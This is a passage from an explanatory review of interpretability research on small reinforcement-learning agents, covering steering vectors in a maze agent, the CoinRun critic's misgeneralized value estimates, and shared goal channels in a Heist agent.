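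A reader of the forum post pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the input image would erase it, and proposed trying the same subtraction at later and later layers. The reader's idea was that the layer where it stopped working would show where the network begins to plan its moves. The experiment is sensible because a layer that combines the positions of the mouse and the cheese should represent the cheese differently as the mouse moves. However, the subtraction could fail for other reasons, so a failure alone wouldn't prove that planning had begun.

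The researchers made a similar vector for the corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could reach the far top right of the grid, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. In one maze where it normally settled towards the bottom right, it went all the way to the top right. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner.

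Mini and colleagues also got both effects when they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time. The agent's attractions to the cheese and the corner therefore seem at least partly separate. This fits the shard interpretation, but an agent with one fixed value for the cheese and another for the corner could also have separate attractions.

### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it

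One reader suggested that channel 55, which tracks the cheese, might encode a belief instead of a motive. Turner and colleagues spoke of motivation mainly because different cheese-tracking channels seemed to promote the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. They found that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner.

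A change in belief should alter where the mouse looks for cheese, while a change in motive should alter how readily it goes for cheese in the same place. Most of the evidence suggests a change in belief. Moving the positive value in channel 55 changes where the mouse heads, and subtracting the cheese vector usually has much the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the vector controlled how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often, at least in mazes where it usually doesn't.

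When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse in most of their examples headed for the top right instead, even though these channels then carried the values that real cheese at the bottom right produces. So it is unlikely that the mouse ignores distant cheese only because the network hasn't detected it by this stage. The later layers must either fail to compute the route or give distant cheese too little weight.

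This fits the later finding that many channels in the last convolutional layer often point to the top right when the cheese is outside its training region. The network seems to represent the cheese's position correctly halfway through, but near the end it often has the wrong direction. Either poor navigation or weak motivation could cause this, so the internal evidence narrows down where in the network the problem arises but doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

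The reader also argued that changing a smarter agent's beliefs would be an unreliable way to control it, because it is hard to predict what an agent with complicated plans will do with a false belief. The reader thought changing its values might have more predictable effects. Turner agreed that redirecting an advanced AI by changing its beliefs was probably impractical, and said he was more interested in how training shapes motivation. In a maze with one piece of cheese, the effect of a false belief about the cheese's position is fairly easy to predict, so successful steering there is little evidence that it would work on agents with more complicated plans.

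Successful steering does not show that the mouse plans a route. Its response to an edited activation is compatible with a search for a route, but also with a set of learned reactions to cheese in different positions. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a failed attempt to find and redirect goal-directed reasoning in another small agent. It reports finding what looked like reflexes for particular goals, which could be partly redirected. By contrast, *Searching for Goals* summarises research on a game-playing network that appears to plan by searching from both ends.

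### The CoinRun critic

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Attribution maps show how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the critic's estimate. In this experiment, they highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Such maps can help an experimenter decide what to test, but they don't show what would happen if a whole object disappeared. Removing the coin made no clear difference, so any highlighting of the coin would have been a poor guide to its importance.

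The critic's estimates peaked just in front of the end wall, but the agent ran through that wall when it was passable. As with the moved cheese in the maze, changing the level exposed a mistake that would have been easy to make from internal evidence alone.

The mismatch between the actor and the critic is less strange if we treat the critic's output as a forecast of reward. In training, an agent next to the end wall was about to collect the coin, so a high estimate there was correct. The critic learned to predict reward from signs that the level was ending, and it kept doing so when the coin was gone. The actor learned which actions led to reward, and moving right was usually enough, so the two could learn different proxies.

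*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the difference between the actor and the critic to different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to learn some solutions more readily than others. The two share their convolutional layers, so finding a representation of the wall or the coin there would not show which of them used it. To find out, an experimenter would have to change that representation and record the effect on both the value estimate and the action probabilities.

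In an earlier CoinRun study that Turner and colleagues cite, Hilton and colleagues (2020) made small changes to a network that blinded the agent to particular objects and visibly affected its behaviour. More recent research still uses attribution maps. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies two types of map to five CoinRun agents with different learning methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies common interpretability methods to pretrained maze agents. Such studies can show whether different networks respond to similar features, but edits are still needed to find out which features change the agent's choices.

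### Keys, locks and shared channels in Heist

The University of Cape Town thesis on an agent with several successive goals extended the maze research to the Procgen game Heist. The agent must collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem. The network had five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and it learned to play the game almost perfectly.

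The next test used a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a key or the gem in each of the four arms. The agent could have gone directly to the gem, but it collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. In training, it had needed the blue key first whenever all three locks were present. Its preference for the blue key persisted even when the key had no use, much as the agent in the keys-and-chests experiment collected keys it couldn't use.

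The agent was made to follow the same route in a T-shaped maze several times, with a different key or the gem at the end, to see how the network represented each object. The same channels responded each time, but at different levels. Their activity over the course of a run was highly correlated between objects, averaging 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later layers. The level of activity seemed to indicate which object the agent was pursuing.

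This was tested by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first in 52% of runs. The agent could still find its way around, although it more often collected nothing when the changes were extreme.

Adding a single number everywhere in the layer redirects the agent to the green key almost every time, even though that number contains no information about where the key is. The layer must already contain the positions of several objects, and the change affects which one the agent pursues. Redirecting an agent, as in the maze experiments, therefore doesn't prove that the experimenter has found the representation of its new target.

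The edits may also work in a way that the network never normally uses to choose a target. Most of the successful edits to individual channels at a single location needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

Another experiment avoided extreme activation values. The network had strongly negative activations in regions that the agent still needed to visit, and these moved close to zero as it collected the objects there. The author set the activations in selected regions to zero, without blocking any path. In the cross-shaped maze, the agent always avoided those regions and went to one that the author had not changed. It did so even when the objects had swapped places, so this mechanism seems to mark places to visit rather than particular objects.

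The same concern applies to the +5.5 edit in the maze agent, whose strength the researchers chose because it worked. Resampling is more convincing in this respect because every value comes from a real maze. But it combines eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another, and that combination may not occur in any actual level.

The result also depends on which layer a researcher examines. In the Heist network, a simple classifier could identify the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy from a middle layer, but only 20.4% from the last one. The direction of movement was easiest to identify from a layer between those two, with 67.3% accuracy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar result for a language model moving through a grid. The positions of the agent and its goal were easiest to read from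 the middle layers. Failing to find a goal near the output is therefore weak evidence that the network never represented it.

The thesis contrasts the Heist agent's shared channels with the maze agent's dedicated cheese channels, and suggests that networks may use different methods depending on whether they have one goal or several. This is plausible, but the two networks also differ in size and training, and most of the detailed Heist results come from one saved version of one network.

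The contrast between the eleven cheese channels and the shared channels in Heist may also be less sharp than it looks. Cheese is the only object in the maze, so a channel that tracked any object worth reaching would look the same as a cheese channel. Replacing the cheese with a key or a gem would test this. If the eleven channels also tracked the new object, they would be more like the shared channels in Heist than their name suggests.
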